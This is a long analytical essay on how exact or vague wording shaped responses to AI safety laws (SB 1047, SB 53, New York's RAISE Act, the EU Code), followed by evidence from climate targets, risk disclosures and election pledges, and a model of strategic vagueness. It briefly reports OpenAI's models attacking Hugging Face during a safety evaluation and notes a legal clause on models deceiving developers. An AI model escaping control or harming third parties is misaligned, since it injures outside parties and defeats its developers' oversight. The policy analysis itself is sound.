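More than 140 technology companies signed one letter against the bill, organised by the investment firm Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The number of objectors can be quite different from the number of distinct objections. By June 2024, 62 organisations had registered a position with the Assembly committee, and only four made it conditional on amendments. The opponents included the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, two groups whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model. The state Chamber of Commerce had written on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, so many of the opponents may have shared the same few arguments.

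Individual letters are more informative. Anthropic (2024) sent its first letter on 23 July. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote on 2 August, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or host open-source software, wrote on 8 August. OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) is dated 22 August.

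| Letter | Objections to clauses | General objections | What the writer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Incident deadline, fine-tuning threshold, penalties before any harm, protection for contractors who report problems | Nobody yet knows the best safety practices | A list of amendments, in return for support |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Computing and cost thresholds, statements under penalty of perjury, "reasonable assurance", shutdown powers | Harm to California's economy, conflict with the US Constitution | A law about harmful outcomes instead of development |
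| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | "Reasonable assurance", the definition of open source, rules for updating thresholds | Burden on open-source developers | Clearer definitions and significant structural changes |
| OpenAI | None in any detail | National security is a federal matter, and talent may leave California | Federal rules instead |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | None | The bill is premature and duplicates federal work | A veto |

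Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for risks from biological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI could have sent nearly the same letter about any state law on frontier models. The letter didn't mention the 10^26 threshold or the 72-hour deadline, both of which OpenAI could have disputed.

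The two general letters came last, after Wiener had amended the bill on 15 August, when there was less chance of changing its wording. But timing can't fully explain why they were general, because Anthropic wrote a second detailed letter on the same day as OpenAI.

Andreessen Horowitz sent the most detailed of the hostile letters, citing the bill by section and subsection, but it misread parts of the bill. It noted that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would triple within a year. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Developers had trained the three models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26, and by the committee's figures none of them had reached it. The firm also argued that many startups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill counted what a developer spent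 on computing power for one model, not what it raised from investors.

Its point about growth was better. It cited a 4.1-fold annual increase in computing power for training, and at that rate developers using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months. Exact wording let readers check the critics' claims as well as the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) relied on the same $100 million figure to argue that the bill would spare nearly all startups.

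The vague clauses also drew plenty of criticism. Andreessen Horowitz and the Mozilla group quoted the definition of "reasonable assurance" and complained that it left developers unsure what was required. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) called the bill's standards "exceedingly ambiguous" and feared that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards", although the bill expressly did not require certainty.

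Companies that would have to obey an AI law have a strong reason to identify vague words in the bill and ask for clearer ones, since a court or regulator may read the vague words more strictly than they do. In companies' own frameworks, by contrast, vague wording usually protects the company that wrote it.

Anthropic broadly wanted exact rules about which companies the law covered and loose rules about what those companies had to do. It asked for a "more objective and predictable" fine-tuning threshold, but also for lower expectations of "completely precise" testing procedures. It compared safety protocols to "wet clay" and wanted the state to let companies decide what went in them. Its own policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic reported that applying it to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. This combination of exact and loose rules would suit a company's interests,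 but it is also reasonable if nobody knows which safety measures work.

### What the amendments changed

Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes of 15 August and the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with his account and with what Anthropic said was still missing.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the amended bill |
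|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A fixed threshold of $10 million |
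| Stop requiring developers to specify every test before training | Developers must record specific tests before release instead |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing centres | Not adopted |

A small difference in the wording of the fine-tuning clause can greatly change who is exempt. For a model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's formula and the amended bill both set the threshold at $10 million of fine-tuning spending. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on fine-tuning, while the amended bill kept the threshold at $10 million.

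Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The new phrase is hardly more exact in ordinary English, but courts have long applied it in negligence cases, so lawyers have past decisions to consult.

Calvin attributed the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and rarely said whose comment had prompted which amendment. Several critics had asked for some of the same changes, but Anthropic's requests match the amendments too closely to be a coincidence. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

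The amendments did not satisfy critics who rejected the bill's basic approach. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, acknowledged the amendments but said they could not fix the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse. Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), welcomed the new public reporting requirement but still opposed the bill's "underlying construct". Lofgren had written earlier, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the bill depended on standards and tests that did not yet exist, a substantive objection that Wiener could not have answered by rewriting a clause.

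Detailed criticism therefore does not show whether a critic wants to improve a bill or defeat it. Andreessen Horowitz criticised clause after clause of a bill it considered unnecessary. It is a better sign that a critic wants to improve the text if they propose replacement wording and become more favourable when the bill's author accepts it, as Anthropic did.

### The veto and the computing threshold

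Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the same thresholds would catch too many developers.

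Newsom disputes that training computation is a valid measure of danger. It is at best a rough guide, and it becomes rougher as developers learn to get more ability from each operation. Lawmakers use it largely because developers can estimate it before training starts and a single number is simpler to apply than a judgement about what a model might do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one tenth of California's.

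A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which used the same 10^26 threshold and also applied in full only to the largest developers. This suggests that the threshold was not his decisive objection to SB 1047. He could reply that a law's coverage matters less when its requirements are lighter, and SB 53 required much less than SB 1047.

### SB 53 and its definition of an incident

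The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in July that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The bill required developers to explain whether and how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks, but let them choose the methods. Under the law that took effect in January 2026, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. It must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

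Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. A company that promises less in its framework therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a $100 million model could have cost ten times as much.

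SB 53's design softened some of the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade groups, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. We can't infer that looser wording caused the change, because SB 53 also imposed lighter duties and drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto.

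OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, it warned that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the cost of regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. SB 53's main duties were for large developers, so this was a better argument against state regulation in general than against this bill.

The committee's analysis describes an unusual provision in the July draft. If the attorney general later redefined which developers the law covered, the office was to aim for definitions that people other than the developer could verify. Outsiders would struggle to verify a limit based on computing power unless companies published how much they used. Annual revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts.

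The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed why exact definitions matter. According to KQED, the law requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The July 2025 draft was broader. Its definition of a critical safety incident included loss of control of a model that caused death, bodily injury "or damage to rights in money or property". It exempted evaluations only in a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

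Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if it cost Hugging Face money, which is likely. A critic can therefore identify the few missing words that would have made a difference and ask legislators to restore them. KQED reports that the authors softened the bill to overcome industry pushback, but not who asked for this change. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished.

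In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for compulsory monitoring and for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, but he added that the protections might still be necessary. His objection was mainly about who would bear the cost. OpenAI's request gave few details for anyone to dispute, such as how quickly a monitoring system should raise an alarm or how many dangerous incidents it could miss.

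### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act normally requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, the same deadline that Anthropic tried to remove from SB 1047. California now gives them 15 days. Critics of the shorter deadline can say, as Anthropic did in 2024, that it distracts the people dealing with the incident. Supporters can reply that a first report can be brief, and that two weeks is a long time if a model is still causing damage.

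New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Legislators had voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to allow fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The negotiated version kept the exact deadline and dropped the ban, which was vaguer but much more demanding. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a threshold based on $100 million in computing costs with California's $500 million in revenue. Readers can compare the two texts, but they can't tell from them what each side asked for in the negotiations.

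Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The California committee had proposed amending SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect at the start of 2027, so nobody has yet seen how companies will respond to a report or audit under either law.

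### Successive drafts of the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which went through four public versions between November 2024 and July 2025. Close to a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could take part in the discussions. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act.

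One measurable requirement became looser between the last two versions. The third draft, of March 2025, referred to the third of RAND's five security levels in its minimum goal for securing model weights. The final version lets each developer define its own goal, as long as it covers threats from insiders and from criminals and other non-state attackers. Readers of the third draft could look up RAND's level and argue that it was too weak or too expensive. Under the final version, they need to see what each company has written. The change followed a round of comments, but the comments may not have caused it.

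Some rules in the final Code are very exact. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. The attack on Hugging Face fits the five-day category better than any category in SB 53, although it is less clear how the Code treats a model that a company never intended to release.

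The Code's rules on acceptable risk combine the two approaches. Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, but they choose where to set those tiers. The EU's AI Office can question their choices because it receives the full framework. The public may see much less, since a company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

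Some of the best-known responses to the Code were about regulation in general. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the act. Mistral signed it despite having asked for the delay. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so readers could at least see which parts it rejected.

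### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published in November 2026, contained one number that anybody could dispute, a suggested wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training.

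A critic could ask what makes a model "much stronger", who decides, and whether the wait begins when training ends or when testing ends. They could also ask why the law should require a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Another critic might think 90 days is too short to discover whether a model is hiding something.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning roughly that an industry is shaping the rules for its own benefit. The charge would apply equally well if the waiting period were six days or six hundred. It resembles Kimura's worry about a moat and could be correct, because large companies sometimes benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. To make it a criticism of this plan, Sacks would need to show which provisions would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.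 The waiting period wouldn't obviously do this, since it would mainly affect companies that already have a much stronger model to use.

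## What precise targets have done for scrutiny in climate policy, finance and elections

Dario Amodei runs one of the most closely watched companies in the world, so people were likely to respond to his proposed waiting period whatever its length. Most organisations that publish a number and a date get far less attention. More than a thousand companies set greenhouse gas emissions targets that ended in 2020, listed American companies describe their risks to investors every year, and researchers have collected over 20,000 election pledges. Unlike a few famous AI cases, samples this large can help to show whether precise wording is enough to attract scrutiny.

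### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

A corporate emissions target normally has a quantity and a deadline, so it is clear what would count as missing it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020, using data from CDP, which surveys companies every year about their emissions and targets. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

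A target counted as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but hadn't met it, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without meeting it.

| Outcome of the target | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about it | Companies in the news for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

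Journalists covered about 8% of the cases in which companies met their targets and 3% of the cases in which they missed them. The three companies whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had already admitted missing their targets in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged it. They found no case in which journalists exposed a missed target that the company had not already admitted.

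Finland's national airline, Finnair, shows how a target can disappear. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's financial statements didn't mention its 2020 target when that year arrived. Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. Jiang and colleagues used published emissions to work out the results for some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, and 63% of these would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies in the sample missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported doing so. Some may have had good reasons to drop a target, such as replacing it with a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains few of the cases, because only 15% date from 2020.

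From October 2021, investors who used CDP's data could see the results, but share prices didn't react significantly. Companies that missed their targets also didn't get significantly worse media sentiment, lower environmental ratings or more environmental shareholder proposals than companies that met them. The one exception was MSCI, a ratings firm, which marked down companies that had missed easy targets. Yet when companies first announced their targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved on average.

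The outcome was different for two companies whose missed targets made headlines. In the days around the news, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, after adjusting for the wider market, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases prove little, since other news could have moved the shares. But if investors react when somebody tells them about a missed target, companies that admit failure will suffer most. AI critics have also relied on companies' admissions, most clearly when OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex fell short.

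These results count against the premise that someone will look, at least for an ordinary company. Every target in the sample had a number and a date, so the results don't show that vague targets would have drawn just as little attention. The search for news stories relied on words in headlines, such as "target" and "missed", so it would have overlooked an article that mentioned a failure further down. The companies also reported their own progress, so some of the 633 successes may be doubtful.

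The numbers were still useful, because three researchers could go back years later and count the failures. They could not have done that if the companies had promised only to act responsibly on climate change.

### Named risks in company reports

The climate study has no vague group for comparison, but research on financial reports does. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to include a section on their main risks in their annual reports. Many companies fill it with general warnings that could apply to any company. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific these sections were and whether readers reacted differently to the more specific ones.

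Hope and colleagues' software counted seven kinds of detail (people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates) and divided the total by the number of words. "We depend on a foreign supplier" would score zero. "We buy 40% of our chips from TSMC in Taiwan" has three details in ten words, so it would score 0.3. The average was about 0.05, or five details per hundred words. To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate 94 of the sections by hand. The students' ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores.

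The study covered 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. In the three days around a report's publication, the company's share price moved by 4% on average, up or down, after adjusting for market movements. An increase of one standard deviation in the specificity of the risk section, which is a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with a slightly larger price movement, by about 0.08 percentage points, and about 2% more trading.

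Companies that write specifically may also differ in other ways that make their shares more volatile. Hope and colleagues adjusted for many such differences and ran a placebo test. They compared each company's 2006 score with its share movements from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section existed, and found no relationship. This makes it less likely that the score just reflects a lasting trait of the company, though it doesn't prove that the wording caused the reaction.

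A second test used forecasts from the bank Morgan Stanley, whose analysts publish an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic valuation of each company. If the analysts understand a company's risks, the central valuation should be more likely to be far off when the gap between the other two is wide. In 627 observations, this was true for companies in the top fifth for specificity but not for those in the bottom fifth. Specific wording may therefore help expert readers judge how uncertain they should be, although all the evidence comes from one bank.

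All this measures whether readers used the information, not whether they criticised it. The study's two clearest examples of criticism are complaints about missing detail. An SEC official told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". In 2015 investors sued the retailer Wayfair for discussing the risk of competition without naming its competitor Overstock. In both cases the critics had legal means to press the company for an answer, which most critics of AI frameworks lack.

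The measure also differs from the kind of specificity that matters for AI commitments. OpenAI's threshold of one fifth of the 2024 time would score well because it contains a fraction and a date, even though its "several months" is undefined. Company risk descriptions are also warnings rather than promises. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that these warnings may protect a company legally when it makes statements about the future, whereas an exact promise in an AI framework has roughly the opposite effect under SB 53. The results are therefore more relevant to the risk assessments that AI developers publish than to their promises.

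Even there, the results may not apply to AI developers, which spend heavily on research and development. Companies that spent more on it, and so had more secrets to protect, tended to write less specifically. When Hope and colleagues split the sample, specific wording made a significant difference only among companies with no research spending.

### Election pledges that researchers can test

Political scientists who study whether parties keep their promises must first decide which statements are definite enough to check. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. An earlier version (2016), with 18,743 pledges, explains the method.

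A statement counts as a pledge if researchers could gather evidence showing whether the promised action or outcome happened. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" fails this test despite its firm verb. A statement that uses "We support" counts as a pledge if what follows is testable. SaferAI's researchers put more weight on the verb when they scored AI frameworks.

Researchers don't always agree on what is testable. Nine of them read the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and identified 99 pledges between them, of which the average pair had both picked out 74%. Researchers agreed more often on whether a party had kept a pledge. When seven of them rated 40 pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled, pairs gave the same answer 93% of the time.

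By comparison, the two raters who scored AI companies on the White House commitments agreed on 76% of their answers, even though they had only two options. This contrast is probably the best available evidence that precise wording makes it easier to agree on whether somebody has kept a promise. The comparison is imperfect because the pledge researchers had already removed vague statements and gave every rater the same evidence, whereas the White House raters had to judge whatever each company had chosen to publish.

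Parties that enter government keep most of their testable pledges at least partly. In the 2016 version, the figure was 59% overall and 86% in the United Kingdom, where every government studied was a single-party majority. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises.

People are better at judging whether parties kept their promises when researchers ask about particular pledges. *Trust and citizens evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) used a 2014 survey about six pledges that the parties in Britain's coalition government had made before the 2010 election. For each pledge, at least 1,892 people gave an opinion on whether the parties had kept it.

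| Pledge | What happened | Most relevant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap university tuition fees | The government trebled them to £9,000 | 80% said not kept |
| Cut net migration below 100,000 a year | It fell to about 150,000, then rose | 61% said not kept |
| Scrap ID cards and new biometric passports | Kept | 60% said at least partly kept |
| Scrap compulsory retirement ages | Kept | 54% said at least partly kept |
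| Raise the tax-free allowance to £10,000 by 2011–12 | Kept, but late | 54% said at least partly kept |
| Increase health spending in real terms every year | Partly kept | 48% said not kept |

These figures leave out people who answered "don't know", so they make the public look better informed than it was. Still, even people who could answer none of the survey's political knowledge questions did fairly well. Thomson and Brandenburg estimated that such people had a 55% chance of crediting the government with a pledge it had at least partly kept, and a 16% chance of crediting it with one it had broken. For the most knowledgeable, the figures were 71% and 6%. Naurin and Oscarsson, in *When and Why Are Voters Correct in Their Evaluations of Specific Government Performance?*, similarly argue that questions about specific pledges lead people to rely more on what they know and less on party loyalty.

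Distrust still affected the answers. Another group answered the same questions about "proposals", with no mention of parties or promises, and only 38% said the government had not adopted the one on health spending. That pledge was exact, but the outcome was very close. In 2012 the head of the UK Statistics Authority, the official statistics watchdog, told the health secretary that spending in 2011–12 had been lower than two years earlier, but that the change was so small and uncertain that it might be fair to say spending had hardly moved. Read strictly, "every year" means one flat year breaks the promise. Thomson and Brandenburg counted it as partly kept because the government had protected health from the severe cuts it made elsewhere.

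In *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises*, Müller (2020) analysed over 430,000 statements about political commitments in 22 newspapers from four countries. More than 90% did not mention whether the promise had been kept. Among the rest, broken promises came up 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones. With emissions targets, journalists covered successes more often. One plausible reason is that political parties have opponents who want to publicise their failures, whereas much of the news about emissions targets came from the companies themselves.

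Some checking also continues when there is no scandal. A team at Université Laval has tracked Canadian governments' promises since 2013. About a year after the 2025 election, it had classified all 440 of the winning party's promises, rating 12 as broken and 273 as still pending (Université Laval, 2026). A newspaper would be unlikely to report on most of these promises individually.

Pledge research shows that people can often judge a specific promise correctly, especially a famous one. But it excludes vague promises by design, so it can't show whether "respect for families" would have received less scrutiny than a promise about tuition fees.

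### What carries over to AI

Nobody could repeat these studies with the twelve AI developers that have published frameworks, because one scandal at OpenAI could outweigh everything else in the sample. But the small number makes scrutiny easier, since one person can read every version of every framework, as Zhu did. Critics also responded quickly when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, whereas Jiang and colleagues found no news coverage of any of the 320 emissions targets that disappeared.

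The difference in scrutiny probably has more to do with who made the promise than with how exact it was. Naver's promise to test its models every three months is as exact as many emissions targets, but far fewer people follow Naver than Anthropic. If AI resembles climate policy in this respect, outsiders would not learn that Naver had skipped a round of tests unless the company told them.

AI promises are also harder to check after the event. Researchers can compare a government's promises with its laws, its budgets and official figures on migration and health spending. CDP asks companies the same questions every year, so researchers can see when a company stops answering one. AI developers report results in their own formats, if they report them at all. A researcher in 2030 who wanted to count the AI thresholds that companies had missed might not be able to find the scores.

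Compulsory reporting would help, but the climate results suggest that it could also encourage companies to drop their targets. Targets disappeared at 34% of the companies in countries that required environmental disclosure, and at 22% of those elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may drop a target rather than be seen missing it, though the two groups of countries differ in many other ways. SB 53 makes dropping a target harder for large AI developers by requiring them to justify significant changes publicly.

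## Why a developer might choose vague wording

A company that fears missing a target can drop it or avoid setting one in the first place. Similarly, if exact promises attract the most damaging criticism, an AI developer may prefer vague ones even when it knows enough to be exact. This would be strategic vagueness, in which a company chooses loose wording to make itself harder to hold to account rather than because it is really uncertain.

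### What exact wording costs and earns

The most obvious risk of specific wording is an accusation of breach. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards, Nolan reported that the fines could run into millions of dollars. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

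An exact promise also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company later relaxes its standards. This is partly why Stelling and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they will accept. A company might see it as a reason not to, especially after watching critics quote Anthropic's old promise to pause.

Exact promises also leave a developer less room to adapt. Anthropic used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models and now does so only for the next one. Williams and Freund say it had come to see the old approach as "overly rigid". A company that keeps a demanding promise may also fall behind its rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told potential investors that it had delayed training a new model for over a month to protect the weights against theft,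 and that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors.

The main benefit of specific wording is credibility. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Businesses that build products on a model can use a clear policy to judge the risks they are taking on. A definite goal can also focus a company's staff, as Karnofsky thinks it did for Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

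A company that writes exact rules early may influence the law as well. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that published policies could also help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in AI development. If one company promises a safeguard and keeps its promise, a rival will find it harder to argue in court that the safeguard was impractical.

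A developer can gain credibility from vague promises too. The loose understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities may have attracted more recruits than its written policy did.

### A small model

Suppose a developer is choosing how to word a promise. It gains some credibility from any version, risks a loss if outsiders can prove a breach, and may keep some freedom to change course:

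value = credibility − (chance of a provable breach × cost of a breach) + flexibility

The numbers in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Wording | Credibility | Chance of a provable breach | Flexibility | Value if a breach costs 100 | Value if a breach costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40 | 10% | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Vague | 15 | 1% | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Just detailed enough for a legal minimum | 25 | 8% | 3 | 20 | 12 |

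If a breach costs 100, the developer does best with the exact promise. Suppose a new law raises the cost to 200 without specifying how detailed the promise has to be. The exact promise loses 10 in value and the vague one loses only 1, so the developer switches to the vague one, as it would at any cost above about 167. A penalty raised to make companies take their promises seriously would then lead this company to make a promise it can hardly break.

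Better detection can have the same effect. The 10% could be a 20% chance that the developer breaks the promise multiplied by a 50% chance that anyone finds out. If inspectors caught every breach, the chances in the table would double, and even at the original cost the exact promise would be worth 20 and the vague one 23.

A required minimum level of detail changes the result because it rules out the vague promise. A promise that barely meets the minimum gives the developer little flexibility and nearly as much exposure as the exact one. At the higher cost, this minimal promise is worth only 12, so the developer goes back to the exact promise, which is worth 20.

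But a detailed promise can also be undemanding. For example, a promise to run at least one safety test on each model before release is exact and very easy to keep. If this promise had a credibility of 20, a 1% chance of a provable breach and a flexibility of 4, it would be worth 22 at the higher cost, slightly more than the demanding promise. Lawmakers could prevent this by also regulating how much companies must do. Readers could prevent it by giving the easy promise less credit. If its credibility were only 15, its value would fall to 17.

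Even at the higher cost, the exact promise is the better choice for any developer careful enough to keep its chance of a provable breach below 8.5%. Careful developers would keep making exact promises while careless developers switched to vague ones, and readers might learn to treat vague wording as a warning sign. Vague promises would then be less credible, and fewer developers would want to make them.

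A developer risks less by making an exact promise if it can rewrite the promise later. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment under SB 53 just by publishing an updated policy. Suppose the developer foresees half of its breaches and rewrites the promise in time, losing 20 to bad publicity each time. Its expected loss falls from 20 to 11, and the exact promise is worth 29. If a law made promises harder to withdraw, companies might keep more of their promises but word them more vaguely.

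### How SB 53 compares with the model

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably too small to influence the wording much by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the model, adding 1 to the cost of a breach changes the comparison between exact and vague wording by only 0.09. Lost customers, a delayed release or a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine.

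People disagree about whether SB 53 sets a minimum level of detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the law would not stop a large company from announcing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The law firm ZwillGen tells companies that they may have to update existing policies to meet "the level of specificity mandated by SB 53". Both could be right, judging by the list of required topics in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025). A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased model weights, among other things, but it can decide how strong its safeguards are and whether to give any numbers.

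California's SB 53 prohibits "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). In the comments on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one person thought this rule would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the rule does more good than harm if companies must also make sufficiently detailed statements, which SB 53 probably requires. The first commenter pointed out that companies don't have to discuss these risks in podcasts or blog posts, so they still have a reason to say less there.

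This is essentially the argument about a required minimum. A penalty for misleading statements is less likely to silence a company that is obliged to speak. Wilson Sonsini adds that the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should reduce the risk for a company that makes a specific statement and is honestly mistaken. The exemption would help less if a company described its policy accurately and then didn't follow it.

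### Cheap talk and ambiguous candidates

Economists and political scientists have studied strategic vagueness for decades. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener can't verify. They asked how much an informed speaker can credibly tell a listener whose goals differ slightly from the speaker's.

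Suppose only a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely. A regulator wants its restrictions to match the danger, while the company wants them to be 10 points lighter. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company whose model had a danger level of 50 would report 40. The regulator would expect this and stop believing exact reports.

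The company can still credibly say whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator would then set restrictions at the midpoint of that range, which is 35 or 85. If the danger is 60, the company wants restrictions of 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "below". If the danger is 80, it wants 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "above". If the company wanted restrictions at least 25 points lighter than the regulator did, it could not credibly report anything.

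In this model, the company is vague because nobody would believe exact reports. It would do better on average if it could prove such reports, so it has a reason to want outsiders to verify them. The theory fits a company's reports about how dangerous its AI models are better than it fits the company's promises, because a promise is no longer cheap talk if breaking it leads to a fine or a scandal.

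Kenneth Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) treats a political candidate who makes vague promises as a lottery over the policies the candidate might adopt. Voters who dislike risk prefer a definite compromise, but a vague candidate can beat a moderate one if a majority of voters would rather gamble on getting the policy they most want.

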